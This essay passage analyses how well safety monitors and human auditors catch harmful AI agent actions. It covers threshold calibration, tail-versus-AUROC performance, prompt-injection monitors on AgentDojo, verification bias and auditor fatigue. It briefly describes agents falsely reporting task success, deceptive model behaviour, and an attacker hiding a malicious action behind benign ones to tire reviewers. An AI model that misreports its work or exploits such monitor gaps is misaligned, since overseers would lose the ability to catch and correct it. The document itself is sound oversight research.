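The monitor in the million-action deployment misses half of the catastrophic actions. Misses can happen because the operator has too little data to set the right threshold, because harmful and benign scores overlap in the tail, or because a threshold set on the calibration data does not suit current traffic. Each cause needs a different remedy. For example, collecting more benign scores does not reduce the overlap.

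### Three causes of a miss

Suppose an agent deletes a table of customer records, the monitor scores the action 8.4, and nobody audits it. Perhaps the operator had too few benign scores to calibrate the threshold well. With 10,000 scores, the order-statistic rule would set no threshold, so the deletion would pass even with a score of 10. With 30,000, the threshold would be so strict that only about 33 benign actions a day reached audit. If the deletion ranked 60th that day, it could go unaudited even though the staff had time to review it.

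A harmful action can fall below even an accurately estimated threshold if too many benign actions score higher. Suppose a harmful deletion scores 8.4, and 4,000 routine clean-up jobs score higher every day because they also look destructive. The staff would have to audit more than 4,000 actions a day to reach the deletion. Collecting more benign scores would make the threshold estimate more precise, but the deletion would still fall below it. The developer needs a monitor that ranks the deletion above the clean-up jobs.

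The threshold may also be out of date. Suppose the operator set it at 8.8 in a month when the agents ran many authorised security tests. Those tests have ended, and only 20 benign actions a day now score above 8.8. Recalibrating the threshold to 8.1 would use the whole audit budget and catch the deletion. Recalibration would not help if the harmful actions had changed instead. A monitor that caught half of the harmful actions in a test may catch far fewer of a kind the test did not include.

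After a miss, investigators can count how many benign actions scored at least 8.4 that day. If thousands did, harmful and benign scores overlap. If only 60 did, the threshold was too strict, either because the calibration set was small or because traffic had changed. Gao names three conditions for a useful alarm: tail identifiability (the data can certify a threshold), tail separability (some valid threshold catches enough harm), and transport (calibration and deployment cases come from the same distribution).

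### Two monitors with the same AUROC

Two normal distributions show how much overlap AUROC can hide. Let benign scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and harmful scores a mean of m and a standard deviation of s. Then

AUROC = Φ(m / √(1 + s²))

TPR at threshold t = Φ((m − t) / s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The threshold for an FPR of 0.01% is 3.72. Monitor A gives harmful actions scores with a mean of 2.33 and a standard deviation of 1. Monitor B gives them a mean of 3.68 and a standard deviation of 2. Both have an AUROC of 0.95. The table shows where the scores fall.

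| Score | Benign actions | Harmful actions, monitor A | Harmful actions, monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 50% | 1% | 3% |
| 0 to 1 | 34% | 8% | 6% |
| 1 to 2 | 14% | 28% | 11% |
| 2 to 3 | 2.1% | 38% | 17% |
| 3 to 3.72 | 0.12% | 17% | 14% |
| Above 3.72 | 0.01% | 8% | 49% |

The staff would find a catastrophic action about every 122 days with monitor A and about every 20 days with monitor B. Monitor A gives very low scores to few harmful actions, so it catches more of them than monitor B at every FPR above about 16%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so this advantage offsets monitor A's weakness in the tail. A test at an FPR of 10% would not have revealed the difference either, since the two monitors catch 85% and 88% of harmful actions there.

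Carlini and colleagues give an extreme version of this comparison for attacks on privacy. One attack is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about everyone else. Another has a 50.05% chance of being right about any user. The two attacks have the same average success rate, but only the first can expose anyone with confidence.

Scores can overlap even when the agent is not trying to hide anything. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied agents that claim to have finished a task when they have not, such as an airline agent that reports a refund when the database contains no record of it. Advani asked five language models to judge whether customer-service agents had succeeded, using several prompts. No combination of model and prompt had an AUROC above 0.65, even when the judge received the full task specification. The judges treated confident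 closing language as evidence of success, but such language is also common in false claims of success.

Simple detectors based on word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks outside their training data. On a second benchmark, detectors that used the agents' sequence of software calls reached 0.95, while the judges reached at most 0.54. At the same flag rate, such detectors found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge. The overlap therefore came largely from the choice of monitor, and a better monitor could reduce it. But the detectors learned from hundreds of labelled false successes, and the million-action deployment would take years to produce that many catastrophic actions.

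### An audit of activation monitors in four settings

Gao's audit, published in October 2026, contains examples of all three causes. It covers four prediction tasks:

| Setting | What the monitor predicts | Benign calibration cases |
|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether a user's input is high-stakes | 69 |
| LASR | Whether a model will refuse a request | 372 |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will carry out an instruction planted in a tool's output | 100 |
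| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a web agent will fail its task | 23 |

In the first two settings, "TPR" means the share of high-stakes inputs or future refusals that the monitor flags, because neither setting involves harmful actions by an agent. In each setting, Gao compared a monitor of the visible text, a probe of the model's activations and a combination of the two. Gao set their thresholds with the order-statistic rule at 95% confidence, for false-alarm budgets of 5% and 10%. Gao also required a TPR of at least 80% at both budgets, which no monitor achieved. This requirement was a rule for this project, and Gao does not present it as a general standard.

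| Setting and monitor | AUROC | FPR at 5% budget | TPR at 5% budget | FPR at 10% budget | TPR at 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure, joint | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64% | 2.3% | 74% |
| LASR, joint | 0.935 | 2.4% | 72% | 9.1% | 78% |
| AgentDojo, text | 0.786 | 2.7% | 5% | 20.0% | 58% |
| AgentDojo, probe of last token | 0.803 | 0% | 5% | 18.7% | 53% |
| AgentDojo, joint | 0.799 | 0% | 3% | 20.0% | 58% |
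| AgentDojo, probe of mean activation | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, probe | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

The monitor's 64% detection rate for Models Under Pressure, which looks low for an AUROC of 0.957, came at a realised FPR of only 0.7%. With 69 benign cases, the rule had to set the threshold at the highest benign score, which a new benign case exceeds about 1.4% of the time on average. The small calibration set therefore caused some of the misses, since the monitor would have caught more using its full 5% budget.

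LASR had more calibration data, and the main problem at the 5% budget was overlap between harmful and benign scores. When Gao replaced the probe's certified threshold with a less strict one, the plain 5% quantile, the probe's TPR rose only from 72% to 75%. At the 10% budget, the plain quantile raised TPR from 78% to 81%, but the realised FPR was 11.4%. Of the 969 test requests, 207 had also appeared in the training data. On the other 762, the joint monitor caught 71% at the 5% budget and 77% at the 10% budget, so the repeated requests do not explain its performance.

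At the 5% budget, adding the activations to the text monitor raised the TPR in both settings, by 26 percentage points for Models Under Pressure (95% interval 15 to 43) and by 11 points for LASR (8 to 14). Gao therefore concludes only that a high AUROC does not establish that an activation monitor's alarms will be useful, not that activation monitors fail in general.

The most striking results are on AgentDojo, where the probe of mean activation had an AUROC of 0.922. Yet at the 5% budget it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instruction, and at the 10% budget it caught four. Part of the gap arises because the AUROC compares single attempts, whereas each case covers ten attempts at the same task. A case's benign score is the highest among its safe attempts, so false alarms compound over repeated attempts and the threshold has to rise. Even so, all 38 harmful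 cases scored below a threshold that benign cases should exceed about 2% of the time on average.

Other AgentDojo monitors had the opposite problem at the 10% budget and falsely flagged 14 to 15 of 75 benign cases (18.7% to 20.0%). The rule set each threshold at the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores, so about four false alarms were expected. For the last-token probe, Gao calculates that 14 or more would occur only 0.17% of the time if calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. The test used different user tasks, and the threshold did not transfer to them. The TPRs of 53% to 58% therefore depended on about twice the permitted number of false alarms.

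ST-WebAgentBench had too few benign cases to set a threshold at either audit budget. Its test runs contained 2,237 scored steps, but scoring more steps from the same runs would not have helped, because only different types of task counted as independent cases.

Several limits affect how much these results can support:

- Catching none of 38 cases leaves a 95% interval for the TPR of 0% to 9%. Gao had set a minimum of 40 harmful cases in advance and therefore labels the AgentDojo evidence insufficient.
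- Many AgentDojo cases produced both safe and harmful attempts, and 31 of them count in both groups. When Gao used one attempt per case instead of ten, the joint monitor's TPR at the 10% budget ranged from 0% to 96%, depending on which attempt was chosen.
- Gao designed the first two analyses after earlier results were known. The other two used one layer of a single small model, and AgentDojo covered only one type of attack.
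- The four settings are not a random sample, so they cannot show how often activation monitors fail. Gao also did not measure the cost of human review.

The budgets were also 500 to 1,000 times the 0.01% available in the million-action deployment. A monitor that catches 64% at an FPR of 0.7% could still catch almost nothing at 0.01%, and 69 benign cases are too few to rule that out.

### Training for the low end of the curve

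If AUROC gives too much weight to irrelevant thresholds, a developer could train a monitor on a measure that covers only low FPRs. *Support Vector Algorithms for Optimizing the Partial Area Under the ROC Curve* (2016) defines the normalised partial AUC between two false-positive rates, α and β, as

partial AUC = area under the ROC curve from α to β / (β − α)

The partial AUC is the average true positive rate over a range of false positive rates (FPRs). To estimate it for FPRs from 0 to 10% with 1,000 benign cases, an evaluator takes the 100 benign cases with the highest scores and pairs each with every harmful case. The estimate is the share of pairs in which the harmful case scores higher, so the other 900 benign cases do not affect it.

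Monitors A and B have the same AUROC, but over this range their partial AUCs are about 0.71 and 0.83, so partial AUC is higher for B, the monitor with the better tail. In medicine, *Logistic push* (2016) recommends partial AUC for rare diseases, where a test with a high FPR would produce a very large number of false positives. Its example range is FPRs from 0 to 20%.

Such ranges are still very wide for an audit queue. In a partial AUC from 0 to 10%, the part below an FPR of 0.01% can contribute at most 0.001. Narrowing the range to 0.01% would solve this but leave only one benign training case in 10,000 to learn from.

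Gao trained the LASR probe on partial AUC from 0 to 10%, which lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. At the 10% budget, however, its TPR rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its realised FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A developer who chose between the two versions by AUROC would have kept the one that performed worse at that budget.

A second version aimed at the 5% budget had a TPR of 57.4%, much worse than the original's 71.9%. Gao had seen the test results before trying either version and treats the comparison as exploratory. The successful version shows that AUROC and alarm quality can move in opposite directions, but it is weak evidence that training on partial AUC reliably improves a monitor, especially at budgets hundreds of times smaller.

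### Monitors that catch what the model refuses

Even a TPR measured at the right FPR can overstate a monitor's value if the test includes harmful requests that the model would have refused anyway, because flagging those requests adds nothing. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, from September 2026, measured the size of this effect in chat models.

The researchers sent harmful requests from three public benchmarks to Gemma-4-31B-IT, a language model, and sampled eight responses to each. They counted a request as answered if at least one of the eight gave the harmful help. They tested seven monitors: four text guards, two activation probes and Latent Guard, which compares a request's internal representation with those of known harmful and harmless requests. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 benign prompts from WildChat, a collection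 of real conversations.

The study used three versions of a test set of 647 requests. The table gives the results for the version that the model answered most often, in which it answered 340 requests and refused 307. The ratio is the share of refused requests caught divided by the share of answered requests caught. The last column gives the ratio after the researchers reset the 1% thresholds on a second benign pool, from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

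| Monitor | AUROC | Refused requests caught | Answered requests caught | Ratio | Ratio, second pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 55% | 26% | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 63% | 55% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% | 3.2 | 8.1 |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% | 3.2 | 11.3 |
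| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% | 2.8 | 3.1 |

Every monitor caught a larger share of the harmful requests that the model refused than of those it didn't refuse. At a 1% false positive rate, the attention probe caught 45% of all harmful requests, which is the figure a standard evaluation would give. It caught 22% of the harmful requests that the model didn't refuse, where an alarm could have made a difference.

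The second benign pool was harder. The original thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of its prompts, so they again did not carry over. Keeping the FPR at 1% required stricter thresholds, which widened every monitor's gap in catch rate between refused and answered requests. Looser thresholds narrowed the gap but did not remove it. At a 10% FPR, the four text guards still caught refused requests 1.7 times as often as answered ones on average.

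The model may have answered the milder requests, which a monitor might reasonably rank lower, so the researchers repeated the comparison within eight categories of harm. With the text guards pooled, the ratio stayed above 1 in every category, from 1.13 to 1.88, though severity could still vary within a category. The researchers attribute much of the gap to the model and the monitors using the same features of a request to recognise harm, so they tend to miss the same requests.

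If so, adding another monitor may achieve little. The researchers tested all 21 pairs of monitors under a rule that flagged a request when either monitor did, with stricter thresholds to keep the combined false positive rate at 1%. No pair did better than the best single monitor. Averaging the two monitors' rankings helped for only one pair.

The results for gpt-oss-safeguard are less certain than they appear in the table. Its scores were so close to 1 that numerical noise decided some verdicts, and 17% to 25% of its verdicts changed between runs. The researchers used the majority verdict of three runs. The gap was not specific to Gemma, since it also appeared on a second model, Qwen3-32B. The text guards' ratios on that model ranged from 1.0 to 3.4, and the gap nearly disappeared for the best guard.

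All the requests were single messages in English, and the results could differ for an agent's actions. But agents also refuse some harmful tasks, so the catastrophic actions that reach a monitor are the ones the agent's own safeguards failed to prevent. If the monitor relies on warning signs similar to those the safeguards use, its TPR will be lower for these actions than for a general collection of harmful examples. An evaluator can check for this by recording which test tasks the agent refuses and then reporting the TPR for the others separately.

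### Measuring the TPR for catastrophic actions

The million-action deployment provides enough benign actions in a day to measure the FPR, but only about 36 catastrophic actions a year. Staff also learn of a missed action only if its damage comes to light. Suppose the agents take 20 catastrophic actions in 200 days, the monitor flags ten, and staff later discover four of the ten misses. The TPR calculated from the 14 known cases would be 71%, although the true TPR is 50%.

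Even a complete record of catastrophic actions would contain few cases. If a monitor catches all of n independent catastrophic actions, the highest miss rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which the rule of three approximates as 3/n. For 50 catches out of 50, this upper limit is 5.8%. The table gives the limit for different values of n.

| Catastrophic actions, all caught | Time to collect them | Highest miss rate at 95% confidence | Average time between misses at that rate |
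|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 days | 26% | 39 days |
| 50 | 500 days | 5.8% | 172 days |
| 299 | 8 years | 1% | 2.7 years |
| 2,995 | 82 years | 0.1% | 27 years |

The TPR is less certain for a monitor with a weaker record. With 25 catches out of 50, the 95% interval for the TPR is 36% to 64%, so the staff might find a catastrophic action anywhere from every 16 days to every 28 days.

Developers can get more cases by staging harmful actions in a test environment. They need only enough of these to estimate the TPR, because they set the threshold using benign traffic. With 200 independent staged actions and a TPR of 50%, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, even at an FPR of 0.01%. Making sure that the staged actions resemble real ones is harder. A monitor's TPR on 200 variations of one scenario is weak evidence of its TPR on other scenarios. The jailbreak detectors, for example,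 caught nearly all attacks from one family and almost none from another.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a further obstacle for detectors of strategic deception, where a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. Testing such a detector requires examples confidently known to be deceptive or honest. Smith et al. argue that researchers do not yet have enough of these examples, because whether one counts as deceptive depends on what the model believes and intends.

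A single deceptive-looking transcript does not settle whether a model intended to deceive. Similarly, a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may intend to make its owner believe that it needs the toilet, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. The owner could look for evidence by seeing whether the dog behaves differently when the owner is clearly sceptical. Researchers can run similar tests on a model by changing the circumstances.

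In staged scenarios, the model often has to play a character, which makes its intention even less clear. In one scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who has hidden a security incident from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but wrote the reply as fiction, describing the agent's posture and voice. The answer would count as dishonest under MASK, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was deceiving anyone.

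They also asked several models whether MASK's prompts were likely to occur in real use. Larger and newer models generally rated most of them much less plausible than prompts collected from real applications. When asked who had probably written the prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher for the MASK prompts but rarely for the real ones. The question may have led the model to recognize that the setting was artificial, so this does not prove that it had done so while playing the character.

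A contradiction also doesn't always indicate a lie. When the researchers told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different model, it usually kept claiming to be Qwen even under questioning. The researchers think the instructions may have changed what the model believed about itself. If so, a test that labelled its answers as lies would penalise a detector for correctly treating them as honest.

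Mislabelled cases can make a monitor look much better than it is. Suppose 100 test cases are labelled as deception, but 40 of them are only role-play. If the monitor catches 95% of the role-play cases and 30% of the real deception, it catches 56 cases in total. The evaluator would then report a TPR of 56%, although the TPR on real deception is 30%.

Evaluators can make labels much clearer by using only cases in which the model states its deceptive plan in its written reasoning, but a monitor may then learn only to recognise such statements. Smith and colleagues note that the test would provide no information about deception that the model does not put into words. A detector developed on simple cases might still work on serious ones, as has happened in other areas of machine learning, but evaluators cannot check this without trustworthy examples of serious deception.

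Harm that does not depend on intention is easier to label. Deleting the only copy of a customer database is harmful whether the agent meant to deceive anyone or made a mistake. An evaluator can stage that deletion in a copy of the company's systems and know the correct label. The staged deletion may still score differently from a real one, which would occur midway through a long task, among thousands of legitimate commands. If an agent could choose actions that score low, any TPR measured on other actions would overstate how often the monitor catches that agent's harmful actions.

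## What a small number of human audits can measure

In each audit, a person labels one action as harmful or benign. After 200 days, the staff of the million-action deployment have 20,000 labels and have found about ten catastrophic actions. The estimated precision of the flags is therefore 0.05%, with a 95% interval from 0.024% to 0.092%. The labels contain no information about the TPR, because the staff would find ten catastrophic actions whether the agents had taken ten and the monitor had flagged them all, or the agents had taken 100 and the monitor had flagged a tenth of them.

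### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when doctors give the definitive test mostly to people who tested positive on an earlier one. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the example of a clinic that screens 500 patients with an imaging test. Of the 100 patients with abnormal images, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal images, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients who had a biopsy, imaging detected 50 of 55 cancers, a TPR of 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal images had a biopsy, so the count leaves out most of the cancers that imaging missed.

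The standard correction, by Begg and Greenes, applies the cancer rate found in each group to the whole group. In the abnormal group, 50/75 of 100 patients is about 67 cancers. In the normal group, 5/40 of 400 patients is 50. The corrected TPR is 67/117, or 57%. For a monitor, the formula is

corrected TPR = F × p_F / (F × p_F + U × p_U)

where F and U are the numbers of flagged and unflagged actions, and p_F and p_U are the harmful shares among the audited actions in each group.

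The correction assumes that within each group, the choice of whom to verify is unrelated to who is ill. If doctors had chosen the 40 patients because they felt a lump, the rate of 5 in 40 would be too high for the other 360. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* describes a version that also adjusts for recorded information that influenced the choice. An auditor who opens an unflagged action because a customer complained causes the same problem, and the operator can adjust for it only if someone recorded the complaint.

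Even when the assumption holds, the estimate is unstable if the verified cases include few misses. With two cancers among the 40 biopsies instead of five, the corrected TPR would be 77%; with one, 87%; and with none, 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected TPR of 100% because its verified patients included no missed cases. One missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%.

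Another simulation modeled screening studies with 5,000 patients, 10% of them verified, and a true AUROC of 0.75. The middle 95% of corrected estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86, a range about as wide as the interval from a study of 100 fully verified patients.

### Random audits below the threshold

To use the correction, the operator needs labels for unflagged actions. Suppose the staff reserve 20 of their 100 daily audits for unflagged actions chosen at random, which gives 7,300 a year. If they find no harm in a year, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.04% on the harmful share of unflagged actions. That limit is about 4,000 times the assumed base rate, and at that level 410 harmful actions a day could go unnoticed. Audits of flagged actions find about 0.05 harmful actions a day, so the TPR could be anything from 0.01% to 100%.

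The monitor actually catches 50% of catastrophic actions, but the corrected estimate would be 100% if a year of audits found no missed ones. If one of the 7,300 audited actions turned out to be catastrophic, it would represent about 137 a day, and the estimate would drop to 0.04%. With one missed catastrophic action in 20 million, the staff would find one about every 2,700 years. Showing with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least half of catastrophic actions would take about 60 million random audits that found none.

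Random audits are more useful for checking that harm is as rare as the operator believes. Any kind of harm that occurs more than 410 times a day below the threshold has at least a 95% chance of appearing in a random audit within a year. An agent that routinely copied customer data into its log files could easily exceed that rate, and if the monitor gave those actions low scores, the flagged audits would never include them.

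### Sampling weighted towards higher scores

Most harmful actions that a reasonable monitor misses should score fairly high, so the staff can audit high-scoring unflagged actions more often than the rest. They then have to undo the imbalance by giving each harmful action they find a weight of one divided by its probability of being audited:

estimated number of harmful actions = Σ 1/π, summed over the harmful actions found

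Here π is the probability that the staff audit that action. *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) adapts a related method to diagnostic tests. The operator has to set the probabilities in advance, and none can be zero. If the staff audit only the highest scores, no weight can correct for the actions they never sample.

A milder, more common harm makes a better example than catastrophes. Suppose agents read files they have no reason to open, and 100 such actions a day go unflagged. Eighty are among the 10,000 unflagged actions with the highest scores, and 20 are among the other 990,000. If the staff audit 18 actions a day from the first group and two from the second, they will find about 53 harmful actions a year, compared with fewer than one if they chose all 20 uniformly at random from the unflagged actions.

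Each find in the first group has a weight of 10,000/18, or 556, so 53 finds in a year correspond to about 80 harmful actions a day. A find in the second group has a weight of 495,000 and would raise the estimate by 1,356 a day, but the chance of such a find in any year is 1.5%. Because of these rare jumps, the 18-to-2 split estimates the total less precisely than uniform sampling does, even though it finds far more harmful actions.

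A milder imbalance works better, because the variance of the estimate is smallest when an action's audit probability is proportional to the square root of its probability of harm. Harm is about 400 times as common in the first group, so each of its actions should be about 20 times as likely to be audited. That means roughly three audits a day from the first group and 17 from the rest.

| Daily audits, high-scoring group | Daily audits, other unflagged actions | Harmful actions found per year | Standard error of the estimated daily total (true total 100) |
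|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (uniform) | 19.8 | 0.7 | 117 |
| 3 | 17 | 9 | 63 |
| 18 | 2 | 53 | 165 |

The best of these splits roughly halves the standard error. Achieving the same reduction without it would take three to four times as many audits. Even with this split, the estimate is still rough after a year's work.

Weighted sampling fails when harmful actions have very low scores. Suppose the low-scoring group contained 500 harmful actions a day instead of 20. With the 18-to-2 split, the staff would still find none of them in about 69% of years. In those years, they would estimate 80 harmful actions a day, with an apparent margin of error of about 22, when the true number was 580. The margin is misleading because it reflects only the group in which they found harmful actions.

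Weighting audits toward high-scoring actions helps find missed catastrophic actions, but not enough. If 80% of them were in the high-scoring group, the 18-to-2 split would find one about every 38 years.

### Auditing to catch and auditing to learn

Auditing an action below the threshold leaves less time to audit flagged ones. The effect on safety depends on how much harm the lowest-ranked flags contain. Monitor B, from the earlier comparison of two monitors with the same AUROC, catches 49% of catastrophic actions with 100 flags a day and 48% with 80. Moving 20 of the 100 daily audits below the threshold would let through one more catastrophic action about every two and a half years.

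That loss is small because the score distribution thins out slowly for harmful actions, and the last 20 flags contain little of the harm. Random audits would directly recover almost none of that harm, so their value must come from what the staff learn. If a random audit exposed a type of harm that the monitor scores too low, and retraining raised the TPR by more than about one percentage point, the gain would exceed the loss.

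*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes active learning, which uses scarce human labels to improve a model, from a review queue, which uses them to handle the cases themselves. Audits just below the threshold serve both purposes to some extent, because harm is more common there than in the rest of the unflagged traffic. An operator who wants to discover unfamiliar harm also needs some audits far from the threshold, even though those audits will almost never catch anything.

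### The auditor's own errors

So far, the auditors' verdicts have counted as correct. In practice an auditor can open a harmful action and close it as a false alarm, so

TPR of the whole system = monitor's TPR × auditors' TPR

where the auditors' TPR is the share of flagged harmful actions that they recognise. With a monitor at 50% and auditors at 70%, the system catches 35% of catastrophic actions, or one about every 29 days instead of every 20. The wrongly closed cases also enter the records as benign, where they can contaminate the next calibration set.

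False confirmations distort the estimated precision even more. If auditors wrongly confirm 1% of benign flags, they report about 20 false incidents in 20 days and an average of 0.7 real ones. The estimated precision would be about 1%, twenty times the true value. A second investigator could easily check one confirmed case a day, but this would not recover the harmful actions that the first auditor dismissed.

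### Why people miss rare targets

Auditors may also do worse because harm is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

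Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013, *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*) tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists at a breast-screening service, which raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where half had cancer.

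The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers. Besides the difference in prevalence, the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study. Evans and colleagues think motivation is an unlikely explanation because real patients should motivate doctors more than a study does. If auditors of AI agents had these miss rates, the TPR of the whole system would be 35% at the clinical rate and 44% at the laboratory rate.

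*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026) is a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It separates sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from other items, from the decision criterion, the amount of evidence a person needs before reporting a target. When targets were rare, the criterion became stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity did not change significantly. The shift in criterion was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that no target was there.

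The size of the shift is uncertain because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias. Since the shift is in the auditors' criterion, an operator might counter it by telling auditors to refer any case they have doubts about to a second team for the final decision. This would mean more false alarms at the first stage.

Few of the studies tested a prevalence below 1%, but only one in 2,000 flagged actions in the million-action deployment is harmful. The closest evidence comes from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search luggage. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2013) analyzed millions of the game's trials and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items. Mitroff later said his group had replicated the effect several times (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to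 Be Missed*).

Researchers disagree about how easily people can avoid such misses. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that many were hasty responses that people corrected when given the chance. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, report that later work found no benefit from allowing corrections in harder searches. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, blame wandering attention. These studies all concern images, while an auditor who reads a transcript and checks who owns a storage account is doing a different, slower task. The miss rates may not apply to auditors, although auditors are under at least as much pressure to expect another false alarm.

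### A simulation of fatigue

Auditors may also become less reliable as they work through a queue. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 hand-labelled actions by coding agents, most of them deliberately difficult. No people took part as reviewers. Three language-model personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, rated how risky the actions were and agreed only moderately. The fatigue came from an assumed formula:

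reliability after ℓ reviews = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity C of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 cases. The reviewer's reliability then falls by two percentage points per case until it reaches 20%. Turan varied how many actions the monitor sent to this reviewer and counted the dangerous actions that got through because the monitor did not send them or the reviewer approved them.

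| Capacity C | Share of actions reviewed at the best setting | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if all are reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing everything was therefore worse than reviewing about two thirds. Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action behind harmless ones to tire the reviewer. With a capacity of 25 and a monitor that sent 88% of routine actions to review, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When the monitor sent only 26% to review, the attack failed until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions.

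Turan says that the main result follows from the assumed formula, and leaves a study of real reviewers to future work. The formula is still useful for planning. If one person with a capacity of 25 audited all hundred daily flags in random order, the formula would give an average reliability of 56%. Five such people auditing 20 flags each would never exceed their capacity.

The order of the queue also matters because, in the formula, an extra case reduces the reliability only of the cases after it. An auditor who starts with the highest scores can add cases at the end of the day without making the earlier reviews less reliable. The auditor can't do this if the agents are paused and each alarm needs an immediate answer.

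### Planted test cases

An operator can measure the auditors' TPR by planting cases known to be harmful in the queue. Airports already do this with Threat Image Projection, which adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener learns afterwards that the threat was a test. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use their method of hidden cases in the same way.

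Planting one case a day would take 1% of the audit budget and give 365 results a year. If the auditors caught 70% of the planted cases, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. If five auditors split the work equally, the margin for each would be about 11 points. These estimates are far more precise than anything the staff can learn about the monitor from real catastrophes.

The result applies only to harm that resembles the planted cases. An auditor who learns to spot staged database deletions may still miss a slow leak of customer records. The software must reveal that a case was planted before anyone shuts down an agent or calls a customer. Evans and colleagues' system revealed this when a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report.

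Planting cases directly in the audit queue tests only the auditors. The operator can test the whole system by staging harmful actions and passing them through the monitor first. If the operator stages 200 such actions, the monitor flags 100, and the auditors recognise 70 of those, the measured TPR is 35%.

Planted cases may improve auditors' performance as well as measure it, because they make harm less rare in the queue. Planting one case a day would raise the harmful share of the queue from one in 2,000 to about one in 100. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T or O among similar shapes, with each target present in 10% of the ordinary trials. Adding trials with planted targets raised the share of ordinary targets found from 68.7% to 74.4% in one experiment. The improvement did not depend on feedback,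 though participants who received it did better overall.

In another experiment, when all the planted targets were the same letter, participants became better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking suggested that this happened because planted targets drew attention towards shapes that resembled them. Becker and colleagues doubt that airports could plant enough varied threats to cover everything a screener might need to find, and harmful agent actions are at least as varied.

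Chen and Howe had less success with a similar method. They compared double reading, in which two people examine every image, with single reading plus many planted targets, at equal workload. In their more realistic test, which used artificial tumours, planting raised both hits and false alarms, with no convincing gain in sensitivity. They had hoped to recommend a clinical trial but decided against it. Double reading also has a weakness: earlier work they cite found that when one searcher misses a target, the other tends to miss it too. An operator can therefore rely on planted cases to measure auditors, but planting may not reduce misses without adding false alarms.

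### Risk and the value of a review

Even a perfect auditor may gain little from reviewing the riskiest case first. Park and colleagues argue that a review is valuable only if it leads to a correction. They multiply the estimated risk that an answer is wrong by how easily a reviewer could correct it and how much the error matters, then divide by the cost of the review.

The test used 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of which had been made wrong in controlled ways. With a budget of 144 reviews, ranking by risk left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed, and ranking by review value left 60.0%. Neither method could have left less than 60% unreviewed, because 144 reviews can cover at most 40% of the 360 wrong answers.

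The difference appeared after repairs, when ranking by risk left 88.1% of the wrong answers uncorrected and ranking by review value left 71.6%. The queue ranked by review value contained about 102 errors that could be fixed using the evidence, compared with about 43 in the queue ranked by risk.

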